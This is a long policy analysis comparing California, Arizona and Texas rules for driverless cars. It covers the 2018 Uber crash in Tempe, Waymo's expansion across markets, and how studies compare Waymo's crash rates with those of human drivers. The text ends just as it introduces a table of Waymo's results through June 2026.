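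The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it traced her distraction largely to Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the cameras that could show whether its drivers were paying attention. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them. The investigators listed two contributing factors outside the company: the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and ADOT's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing."

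Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. The full loop was 11.2 miles, so if most of those trips were complete, the cars had covered roughly 560,000 miles on it, about eleven times the mileage California now requires before driverless testing. Yet Uber's software still could not anticipate a jaywalker. Even with that mileage, someone needed to ask what the system did when a pedestrian crossed mid-block and whether the person at the wheel was watching.

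Uber immediately stopped testing in every city. Eight days after the crash, Ducey directed ADOT to suspend the company's testing in Arizona. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that public safety came first, Fortune reported. Other companies could continue testing as before. Uber had never filed a safety statement with the state because it always had a person in the car.

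The NTSB recommended that Arizona require anyone testing these systems to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers, and have a group of experts review it before granting a permit. HB 2813 required neither the application nor the review. It may also have made a repeat of the 2018 suspension harder. Apart from missing paperwork and some rules for commercial vehicles, ADOT can now suspend or restrict an autonomous vehicle for safety reasons only through the statute's procedure, which depends on the car's mechanical condition. In Tempe, investigators found nothing mechanically wrong with the Volvo. ADOT could argue that the procedure covers more than mechanical faults, because the statute also mentions adjustments to the driving system and "operational measures," but a company with a fleet at stake would have good reason to dispute that.

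Pennsylvania's transportation department, by contrast, published testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced it significantly. A company that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either two people in the car or one with enhanced training. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied because it gave them the state's approval. The department asked each for more information before granting it. When Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania that December, it put two people in each car and drove at no more than 25 mph.

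### Texas

Texas was at first more permissive than Arizona. A 2017 law let a driverless car operate if it could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, met federal standards and had the usual registration and insurance. The company didn't have to file anything with the state to show that its car met these conditions. The law also barred state agencies and local governments from regulating the operation of such cars. SB 2807, passed in 2025, lets state agencies regulate within limits but keeps the bar on local rules, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

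Since May 28, 2026, SB 2807 has required companies to hold a state authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Someone who owns a driverless car for personal use does not need one. As the definition is worded, a company that tests its cars empty or with a driver at the wheel does not need one either. Operating without a required authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

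To apply, the company gives its contact details and a description of its vehicles, and acknowledges that each vehicle:

- can comply with Texas traffic and motor vehicle law;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the required liability insurance, or equivalent self-insurance.

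The company also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how firefighters, police and ambulance crews should deal with the car. There is no fee. The Texas DMV must approve any application that is complete and complies with the rules. The authorization covers the whole state from the first day and never expires, so Texas has no stages and no mileage threshold.

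The agency deliberately kept the application form short. It compared the form with those for its other licenses to avoid asking for unnecessary information, according to *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30* (Gunnels, 2025), a review by the governor's office. The office examined the rules because application requirements can keep competitors out of a market. It invited public comments for 30 days and received none.

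After that, the company must report material changes to its documents within 30 days. It must answer requests for updated information within five days or explain why it needs longer. The authorization lets the company carry paying riders under Texas's ride-hailing law, with some exceptions. For example, its cars don't need four doors, and the state's accessibility pilot program for ride-hailing doesn't apply to it. California, by contrast, reviews a driverless service's plans for disabled riders before the service can start.

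Texas relies mostly on complaints to find out about dangerous cars. The public can check whether a company is authorized and report a safety concern on the same web page, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The DMV acts when a car is not in "safe operational condition" and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It warns that it is unlikely to take administrative action over anything less. It will probably not act against a robotaxi that blocks a bus lane for an hour, though the police can still issue a ticket.

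Even when a car meets the threshold, the Texas DMV cannot stop it immediately. The agency first sends a notice of intent to restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization, and gives the company time to correct the problem. If the company certifies that it has corrected the problem and explains how, it keeps its authorization. Otherwise, the agency issues a decision, which the company has ten days to challenge. A restriction or suspension takes effect only when that decision becomes final. The company can then request a hearing before a separate state office, and it automatically regains its authorization if the hearing does not take place in time.

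Texas can suspend an authorization immediately only when a company fails to update its documents, and Arizona also acts fastest over missing paperwork. Both states can therefore stop a fleet more quickly for an overdue form than for dangerous driving. That makes some sense if the state has only the form to judge by, but it means officials can't act as quickly when a company's documents are in order and its cars are unsafe. In the meantime, police can enforce traffic law against individual cars.

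### The three states compared

The entries for California in this table refer to ordinary cars in paid driverless service.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before entry | 100,000 test miles, half of them driverless; safety case; operating data; passenger safety plan | Written statement on four points; police interaction plan | Written statement on six points; plan for emergency services |
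| Official review | DMV judges whether the risk is unreasonable; CPUC reviews passenger safety | The law requires none | Texas DMV must approve a complete application |
| Stages | Testing with a driver, driverless testing, deployment; separate CPUC permission for fares | None | None |
| Public data | Operating domains and CPUC filings; agencies also collect reports on miles, collisions, hard braking and immobilized cars | Companies that have filed; no regular performance reports | Lookup page for authorizations; no regular performance reports |
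| Remedies | DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke; CPUC authority lapses if the DMV suspends or revokes | Suspension or restriction of a car's registration, after notice and time to correct | Restriction, suspension or revocation, after notice and time to correct |

Tesla shows how these differences affect one company. In California it runs a ride-hailing service with a human driver in every car and is not authorized to carry passengers without one, as Teslarati explains. To remove the driver and charge fares, it would have to complete both rounds of test miles and satisfy both agencies.

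In Texas, Tesla can remove the driver and charge fares as soon as it has an authorization, insurance and ride-hailing permission. It has to state that its cars can obey the law and reach a minimal risk condition, but it does not have to give the state evidence. The application also does not require an operating domain, which Tesla told the CPUC was a trade secret. The same car with the same software could therefore be a chauffeured car in San Jose and a legal robotaxi in Austin. A rider in Austin could not infer from the change of status whether the software had improved, because no official in either state would have assessed it.

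### The case for letting cars in early

Norman argues for Arizona's approach. In California, he writes, companies have waited more than two years between proposing a service and putting it on the road, because several agencies have to agree. Meanwhile, crashes in ordinary cars killed 42,514 people in the United States in 2022 and injured an estimated 2.38 million. If driverless cars crash less than people do, each month of delay allows injuries they could have prevented. He also argues that driverless cars would help people who miss medical appointments because they cannot get there.

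His broader principle is "permissionless innovation," a phrase he takes from the policy writer Adam Thierer. It means that new technology should be allowed by default, and anyone who wants to restrict it in advance should have to explain why trial and error isn't good enough. For cars, this is partly an argument about learning, since engineers cannot predict everything that happens on a street, and a company that drives more will find more of it. Norman also values predictability. Because the Arizona statute lists exactly what ADOT may do, a company can invest without worrying that an official will invent a new requirement.

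Arizona and Texas make entry easy, but companies are still responsible for their cars afterward. Both states require insurance and can ticket the company when its software breaks a traffic law. Injured people can sue, and NHTSA can investigate a defect and oversee a recall anywhere in the country. A company that expects to pay for its crashes has a reason to prevent them, and it knows far more about its software than a state official does.

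The argument about delay is serious, but it assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers. Uber's car was not ready to drive around Tempe without help. A rule that admits companies on their own word will admit careless companies as well as careful ones, and the state won't know which is which until something goes wrong. Norman dismisses some proposed rules as responses to "hypothetical problems rather than empirical evidence." His history of Arizona's policy covers the 2015 order, the 2018 order and the 2021 law but omits the crash.

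His argument is stronger against the particular rules he was criticizing, which would require a human driver in commercial autonomous vehicles. The car in Tempe had a human driver, but no one outside Uber checked how the company supervised her. The NTSB's proposal for an application and expert review was meant to provide that check. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that such a review need not keep companies away.

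Lawsuits and recalls also come late. They work better against a company that has money and expects to be around for years than against one that is short of cash and racing a competitor to market. A recall depends on somebody noticing a pattern. Waymo's November recall followed 11 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes.

The learning argument would be stronger if Arizona collected more data. Norman counts the state's minimal reporting requirements as an advantage. *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*, a presentation by Abruzzo, the ADOT official who deals with these companies, lists "metrics for data collection are vital" among the state's lessons, but mentions putting reporting requirements into law only as a possibility. A state could reasonably admit cars early and watch them closely afterward, instead of requiring evidence before entry. Arizona and Texas admit cars early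 but don't watch them closely, so what a company learns from its mistakes there stays largely with the company unless it publishes.

### Why the states' records cannot settle the argument

In 2019 the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules for automated vehicles worked, and added that California's and Pennsylvania's might not be the best approach. Even now, there are good reasons to doubt that a simple comparison of crash rates in Phoenix, Austin and San Francisco could show which state's rules work best.

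Companies choose which states to test in. Uber went to Arizona because California wanted it to register its test cars. If companies that dislike review choose states without it, those states may have more crashes even if their rules don't affect how anyone drives. A cautious company may also start in Arizona because the streets are easier, which could have the opposite effect on crashes. ADOT lists the climate and the infrastructure ahead of the regulations among the state's attractions, according to Abruzzo.

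The regimes also affect each other. A company that operates in all three states may use much the same software in each, so safety work it does to satisfy California would also protect riders in Phoenix. Phoenix's safety record would then make light rules look sufficient, even though it was partly due to California's rules. But a California permit did not give Uber a better safety culture. The company was testing in San Francisco as well as Tempe in March 2018, so it must have met California's requirements for testing with a driver at the time. Influence can run in the other direction too, as the crash in Arizona helped shape the first testing guidance that Pennsylvania issued.

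Deaths are too rare to show much about whether a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers. According to Norman, Waymo's passengers had ridden more than 20 million miles in the Phoenix area by September 2024. *The On-Ramp*, a newsletter from the law firm Venable, gives an early federal estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles nationally in 2025. At that rate, ordinary traffic would produce about 0.2 deaths in 20 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance might be much safer than human drivers, about as safe or somewhat less safe, and a single death would put its rate at about 4.5 times the national one. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare, but the comparison has to account for differences in streets, speeds, weather and the skill of local human drivers.

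The available crash figures depend on each state's rules. Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA wherever they happen, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. California requires companies to report miles, while in Arizona and Texas outsiders have to rely largely on what companies publish, and a company with a poor record has little reason to publish anything. The crash reductions Norman cites in support of Arizona's model come from Waymo's own safety page. They compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show whether Waymo would have crashed more or less under California's rules.

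More official data does not necessarily solve this. For years, California made companies report how often the driving system disengaged or a safety driver took over. Critics quoted by the NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving when it should disengage, while a cautious company would look worse. The DMV dropped the requirement in its April 2026 rules and now asks for other data, according to Venable.

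A better test would follow the same company through a change in the rules. Texas introduced its authorization in May 2026, and California's new rules are only a month older, so there has been little time for either to show an effect. We could learn something by comparing a company's record before and after a state tightened its rules, if the company kept its software and service area roughly constant and reported miles and crashes in the same way throughout. Such a case may never occur, because companies often update their software and expand their territory.

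### Bills in Congress

Congress could make much of the difference between the states irrelevant. The SELF-DRIVE Act, which would override state restrictions, came before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on May 21, 2026, as an amendment that Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered to a broader vehicle safety bill. According to Venable, members supported legislation on autonomous vehicles but thought this text needed more work, and they agreed to continue working on it over the summer.

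A separate bill, the BUILD 250 Act, would create a federal safety framework for trucks and other commercial vehicles with automated driving systems. Manufacturers would have to meet the applicable standards, demonstrate their competence through a safety case, and report to the government. The House transportation committee approved the five-year, $580 billion transportation package 62-2, also on May 21. The bill would also have Congress's auditors examine what changes NHTSA's crash reporting needs, which might eventually make comparisons between states more feasible.

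States have been cautious about adding restrictions in the meantime. Venable reported in June that most legislatures that considered bills on autonomous vehicles in 2026 adjourned without enacting them. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human drivers in some heavy autonomous vehicles until 2031, after vetoing a similar one the year before.

A federal override would change little in Arizona or Texas, because they have few entry requirements. In California it could remove the mileage thresholds and the DMV's power to refuse a company whose safety case it finds unconvincing. The SELF-DRIVE Act requires the manufacturer to have developed a safety case. Unless Congress also requires a federal official to evaluate it in place of the DMV, the national rule would look much more like Texas's than California's.

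## How Waymo's service area and operating conditions have widened

Waymo runs paid driverless taxis in eight states, under strict rules in California and light ones in Arizona and Texas. Comparing its expansion across states gives some idea of how much the pace depends on regulators and how much on the company.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and spent many years testing with people in the driver's seat (Fast Company, 2025). Its first regular passengers were in the East Valley suburbs of Phoenix, where, according to Waymo (2022), it started an early rider program in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. Arizona would have allowed it to carry passengers without a driver from March 2018 if it submitted a written statement, but Waymo took two more years to offer the public such rides. By 2022 it was giving only hundreds of driverless rides a week.

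### From San Francisco to 18 California counties

Waymo announced in March 2022 that it was taking the driver out of its cars in San Francisco, though it could not yet charge for those rides. When the CPUC admitted the company to its driverless pilot, Waymo was at three stages at once, each with its own service area. It could give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco and in parts of Daly City and Silicon Valley, at any hour and on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph. It could already charge for rides with a safety driver in San Francisco and part of Daly City, but could offer only free rides with a driver in parts of Los Angeles County.

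The table shows how Waymo's paid driverless service then grew in four steps. The dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's August 14, 2026 letter to Waymo.

| Area added | DMV approval | Waymo's CPUC filing | CPUC approval | Months from DMV to CPUC | Who decided at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | By December 12, 2022 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | About 8 or more | Commissioners |
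| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 1.6 | Staff; commissioners affirmed on June 20 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 2.1 | Staff |
| Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, most of Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 8.7 | Staff |

The letter does not give the date of the DMV's first approval, but Waymo already had that approval when it filed in December 2022. Waymo's statement of its operating domain lists May 1, 2025 as the date of the CPUC approval for San José. The certificate attached to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) gives May 19 as the date that approval took effect.

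The commissioners made the first decision themselves, and San Francisco's transportation agency complained that they had set no limits on area, hours or fleet size. Staff have ruled on every expansion since. Several objectors asked the commissioners to review the Los Angeles approval in 2024. Waymo could keep charging fares in the meantime because an approved advice letter stays in effect during such a review, according to CPUC's *Status of All Advice Letters*. The review was narrow, and CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* recommended leaving the approval in place because staff had made no legal error.

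Nobody protested Waymo's San José expansion. The CPUC received 23 letters of support, including ones from the city's mayor, a bicycle coalition and a center for blind people.

The 2026 step took much longer, partly because Waymo waited 68 days after the DMV's approval to file its request with the CPUC. It had filed its two previous requests eight and nine days after approval. The CPUC's staff review took the remaining six and a half months.

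This last step was also by far the largest. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) says that Waymo's report to the CPUC for the third quarter of 2026 lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Yet CPUC staff could approve the expansion alone, because the agency's rules let them decide whatever they can settle "as a technical matter" under an earlier order. Once the commissioners had accepted paid driverless service in one city, extending it to most of urban California counted as a technical matter. That is defensible if the DMV has examined the new roads closely, since the CPUC relies on the DMV to assess the driving, but it meant that a local service became a statewide one without a vote.

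### Cities in other states

After Phoenix, Waymo's next expansion outside California was to Austin and Atlanta, where it partnered with Uber. By November 2025 the public could ride in both, as well as in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area. That month Waymo took the drivers out of its cars in Miami and planned to do the same in Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio within weeks. At first only employees could ride.

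Waymo's announcements show how quickly public access followed. Riders got access in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, 2026, and in Nashville on April 7. Miami and Orlando opened to everyone on April 15. Quartz (2026) reported that driverless cars began carrying employees in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July. Waymo began admitting the public in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on September 1. Tens of thousands of people had signed up by then, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas had also opened to the public by mid-November.

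Waymo took three years in Phoenix to go from its first invited riders to a driverless service for the public. In Tampa and Denver, it went from the first driverless employee rides to the first public ones in less than two months.

Texas's authorization requirement took effect three months after Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, and well after it opened in Austin. Waymo chose the four cities and their opening dates itself, and did not have to get approval from Texas officials or give them any evidence about the cities before carrying the public.

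### How Waymo opens a city

A news report, *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*, describes the steps Waymo usually follows in a new city. People first drive the cars to map the streets. The system then drives with a safety driver on board, and later without one. After this driverless testing, Waymo offers rides to employees, journalists and some customers, and finally to the public.

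Waymo began testing with safety drivers in San Diego in January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America* (2026). Employees began riding without safety drivers in July, and the public in September. Waymo did not have to wait for the CPUC's August approval to start the employee rides, because the CPUC's permits cover rides for the public.

The DMV, however, had approved driverless deployment in San Diego on November 21, 2025, about two months before those tests began. The agency must have relied largely on evidence from other places or from simulation. Under the 25,000-mile rule it adopted in April 2026, the DMV could not approve a new area before such tests today.

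Before its public launch in Los Angeles, Waymo provided more than 15,000 driverless rides there over five months, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 (Waymo, 2024). Such ratings measure whether passengers enjoyed the trip, and passengers may not notice unsafe driving, such as the car cutting off a cyclist. In Austin, employees were riding across 43 square miles at the time, and by September 2026 the service covered 150.

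Waymo opens service to invited riders first partly to ration its cars. Axios reported that Waymo would invite riders on a rolling basis in its new Texas and Florida cities until it had added more vehicles. In Dallas, Waymo admitted nearly 150,000 people from its interest list before opening to everyone. At that scale, limiting service to invited riders makes little difference to safety, because pedestrians and other drivers encounter the same cars either way.

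Waymo has published only a general account of how it decides that a city is ready. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that the company compares its performance in the new city against "a proven baseline" and looks for anything unusual about the city. It adjusts the software where necessary, then validates the result on the road and in simulation. Waymo also told California regulators that it completes "a thorough validation process" before any driverless operation in a new area and keeps monitoring afterward.

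Neither document specifies the baseline, how close to it the cars must come, or who in the company can postpone a launch, so an outsider cannot use them to check whether the cars met the standard in a particular city. Neither specifies how long each stage should last, which matters more now that the stages have become so short.

The shorter stages may well be justified. Waymo says that it finds fewer local peculiarities with each new city and that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments." If so, most of what it learned in Phoenix and San Francisco applies in Tampa, and repeating three years of trials would achieve little. But its 2025 post supports this with a crash comparison pooled across the cities it serves. Because the older cities contribute most of the miles, the pooled figure could look excellent even if a new city did badly. To support the claim, Waymo would have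 to publish separate results for the first months in each city, alongside the results it had predicted.

### Roads, weather, airports, vehicles and riders

The service has also widened in ways a map does not show. In this table, "Waymo" means that the company decides for itself, within traffic law and federal vehicle standards.

| | Position in late 2026 | Who decides in California | Who decides in Arizona and Texas |
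|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 15 markets in eight states | DMV, then CPUC | Waymo |
| Hours | Day and night | DMV | Waymo |
| Weather | Rain and fog; in California, no widespread snow or ice | DMV | Waymo |
| Road types | City streets; freeways in five markets until November 11 | DMV | Waymo |
| Airports | Some, such as San Antonio | The airport, if the DMV has approved its roads | The airport |
| Vehicles | Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai van | DMV, then CPUC | Waymo |
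| Riders | The public, and teenagers alone in eight markets | Waymo, under a safety plan that the CPUC reviews | Waymo |

Waymo's operating hours have hardly changed, since its cars could already drive at night in the driverless pilot. Waymo now has formal permission to drive in a broad range of weather, but it reserves the right to hold its cars back at certain times, in certain weather or around certain road features. The cars also slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.

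Snow is the main condition that Waymo's California permission still doesn't cover. Before its 2026 launches, none of Waymo's driverless cities had regular, heavy snowfall, according to The Robot Report. Denver does, and California's limit doesn't apply there. The Denver service opened in September, so this winter is its first.

**Freeways** came to riders later than ordinary streets. According to Waymo's statement, only the geographic part of its domain has changed since March 17, 2025, so the California DMV had approved freeways by then. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that by November 2026 customers could take freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while other cities had street service only. Waymo planned driverless freeway tests in Dallas as the final step before offering freeway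 rides there. It withdrew freeway rides in all five markets on November 11, the day California barred them, although the order applied only in California.

Airport operators can veto driverless service on their property, a power most cities lack over their streets. San Antonio's airport director welcomed Waymo's driverless rides there, in a statement published by Waymo. Waymo was still testing at Dallas Love Field when it opened its service in the rest of the city to everyone. San Diego's transit agency, which had no power to keep Waymo off the streets, asked for a ban at the airport, according to Axios.

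The Ojai is a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. The California DMV approved it in November 2025, and the CPUC approved it on August 14, 2026. Five days later, Waymo made it available to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Arizona required no comparable approval, so Waymo could have opened the van to all riders in Phoenix earlier. It may have waited for the CPUC before launching in all three cities, or it may not have had enough vans.

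Teenagers are the newest group of riders. Waymo began letting 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone in Phoenix in the summer of 2025 and in Nashville on September 22, 2026. By early December it had added Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, San Antonio and Tampa, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). A parent must connect the teenager's account to their own, and receives a text message with a link to follow each trip.

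None of these eight markets is in California. The safety plan that CPUC staff approved in August keeps the minimum age for an account holder at 18, and staff wanted to know how Waymo would detect a child riding alone. Regulation cannot fully explain which markets are on the list, because Austin, Atlanta and Denver are also missing. Still, a change that Waymo could introduce through its app in Tampa would have to go through the safety plan in California.

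### A wide permission and a narrower service

The area Waymo serves is much smaller than the area where it is allowed to operate. The best public estimates for each city come from a Bloomberg table that *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced on September 1. The figures for Austin and Atlanta come from Uber, and most of the others are minimums.

| Market | Vehicles | Area served, square miles |
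|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | Over 60 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 |
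| Tampa | Dozens | 50 |

The four Texas services cover about 310 square miles in total, while a Texas authorization covers the whole state, which is more than 260,000 square miles. In California, Waymo was serving about 500 square miles two weeks after it received permission to charge fares across large parts of 18 counties. Waymo said expansion would be "gradual and guided by its safety framework," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*. Sacramento was among the areas approved, but Waymo was still validating its technology there.

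Since then Waymo has expanded into part of the approved area at its own pace. On October 27 it announced in a short blog post that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five markets over the following week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The Los Angeles service reached Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach and Torrance, and the San Diego service reached La Jolla. The expansion increased Waymo's total service area by about a sixth, but regulators had already given permission for the California part.

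The CPUC influenced when Waymo first entered San Diego. Waymo employees had been riding in driverless cars there since July, and the public service opened 18 days after the August approval. The review probably delayed that launch, or at least left little room for an earlier one. Once a company is operating in a city, its supply of cars and depots matters more than regulatory approval. Nashville's growth, for example, depends partly on Lyft, which maintains the fleet and opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there in October, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*.

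Regulators have good reasons to approve more territory than a company can use at once. They would otherwise have to rule on every suburb, and engineers are better placed to judge whether new streets differ from those the cars already drive. Waymo has also expanded more slowly than the law allowed in many places. The disadvantage is that a regulator's evidence may be old by the time the cars arrive. The DMV approved the 18-county area in November 2025, but a town on its edge may first see driverless taxis in 2028, running different software in a different vehicle. Waymo would not need new approval for the location, although some changes to its technology could require an amendment.

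Residents also have trouble finding out where the cars are going. Waymo's quarterly filing lists all the tracts it may serve, but the published version leaves out the number of trips in each one. Hubbard therefore treats the larger area as a sign of where Waymo intends to operate more than of how much its service has grown.

### What Waymo filed for each new area

When permission is granted in stages, experience in one place should count as evidence for the next, but the CPUC's letters contain little such evidence. Waymo asked the agency in January 2024, March 2025 and January 2026 to approve an updated passenger safety plan, and each time staff examined whether the plan met the requirements of the 2020 decision.

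For San José, staff pointed to a fuller account of the teams that help stranded cars and their passengers, and to loudspeakers that let Waymo speak to people near the car. They found that these additions showed attention to continuous improvement and suited a larger and more varied domain. For the 2026 expansion, staff noted new training for first responders and a tool for sending a replacement car when a trip is interrupted. These are sensible lessons from running a taxi service, but staff did not base either approval on how often Waymo's cars had crashed, blocked traffic or needed help in the cities where they already operated.

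The CPUC receives such information separately, in companies' regular reports. Its letters include the DMV's conclusions about the driving but not the evidence behind them. A San Diego resident who read both the 2025 and 2026 letters would learn that the DMV was satisfied, but not how the record in San Francisco had contributed to that conclusion.

The San Francisco power outage probably affected one part of the 2026 review. San Diego's transit agency had raised the outage in its protest, and staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures to limit the effect on operations and its messages to riders. Staff found the answer responsive, which is a lower standard than finding that the measures would work in another blackout.

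Neither Arizona nor Texas asks a company for its record elsewhere.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo now operates in 15 markets, up from about two in May 2024. Over the same period, paid rides have grown from about 50,000 a week to more than 500,000, according to Infobae. The fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November, when Waymo recalled all of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

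Waymo expects to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. A month before the first deadline, it was about 3,500 vehicles short.

Most of Waymo's driverless rides are still in California, the state with the most demanding rules. By Hubbard's account of the CPUC data, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That is around 70 percent of 500,000 weekly rides, but the true total is higher, so California's share is somewhat lower. The rules have not prevented a very large service, but this doesn't mean they helped, since Waymo started early in two large, dense markets near its headquarters.

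In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18 percent more than in the second, while the number of rides fell by 3 percent. The cars had no rider on board for 47.9 percent of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars into new areas before launching service there. Remote staff helped a stopped car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the need for human help has so far grown in proportion to the miles driven.

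Nationally, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The total covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but not yet the cities where Waymo opened to the public in 2026.

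## What the crash statistics show

Waymo reports that over those 271.3 million miles, its driverless cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The figure is strong evidence about safety on the city streets where Waymo has driven most, but it excludes freeways.

### How researchers compare a fleet with people

Researchers usually measure crashes per million miles. For a driverless fleet, they get the mileage from the company and the crash count from its reports to NHTSA, which a Standing General Order has required since 2021. For human drivers, they use police crash reports and official estimates of total miles driven.

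The human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A driverless fleet's rate is comparable to the per-car rate, because researchers count only the fleet's own cars and miles. According to Waymo, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

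The researcher also has to choose which crashes to count. Companies report even very minor contact. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. People rarely tell the police about such bumps, so most comparisons use crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. Serious crashes matter most but are the rarest. A company paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), explained that researchers need fewer miles to draw conclusions about minor crashes, or when the two crash rates being compared are far apart.

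Waymo then adjusts the human data to make it comparable to its own driving. It leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It uses records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

Finally, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are not reported to police. This is the easiest adjustment to dispute, and Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 percent to about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.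 Records for human drivers probably miss more of those crashes than Waymo's records do, so these comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

### What Waymo and Swiss Re found

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's safety researchers, is the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison so far. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 and sorts the crashes into 11 types. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes overall than human drivers on all three outcomes. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). The interval is the range of reductions reasonably compatible with the number of crashes observed. Waymo also had 91 percent fewer airbag crashes at intersections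 (interval 76 to 98 percent). It did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types.

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare a different measure, third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold someone else responsible for their injury or damage. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims against Waymo than against human drivers, and no bodily injury claims against Waymo. Gode and Victor, who co-wrote the study, also worked on the Kusano study.

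The follow-up covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent, respectively, as Waymo (2024) reported. All four results were statistically significant, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come only from using newer cars.

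Claims data have the advantage of coming from insurers, which lose money if they misjudge risk. They also reflect fault more closely than crash counts do. But they miss some harms for which a company was responsible, because injured people don't always file claims.

Waymo updates its own comparison every quarter. This table gives the results through June 2026, with the human benchmark after each slash.

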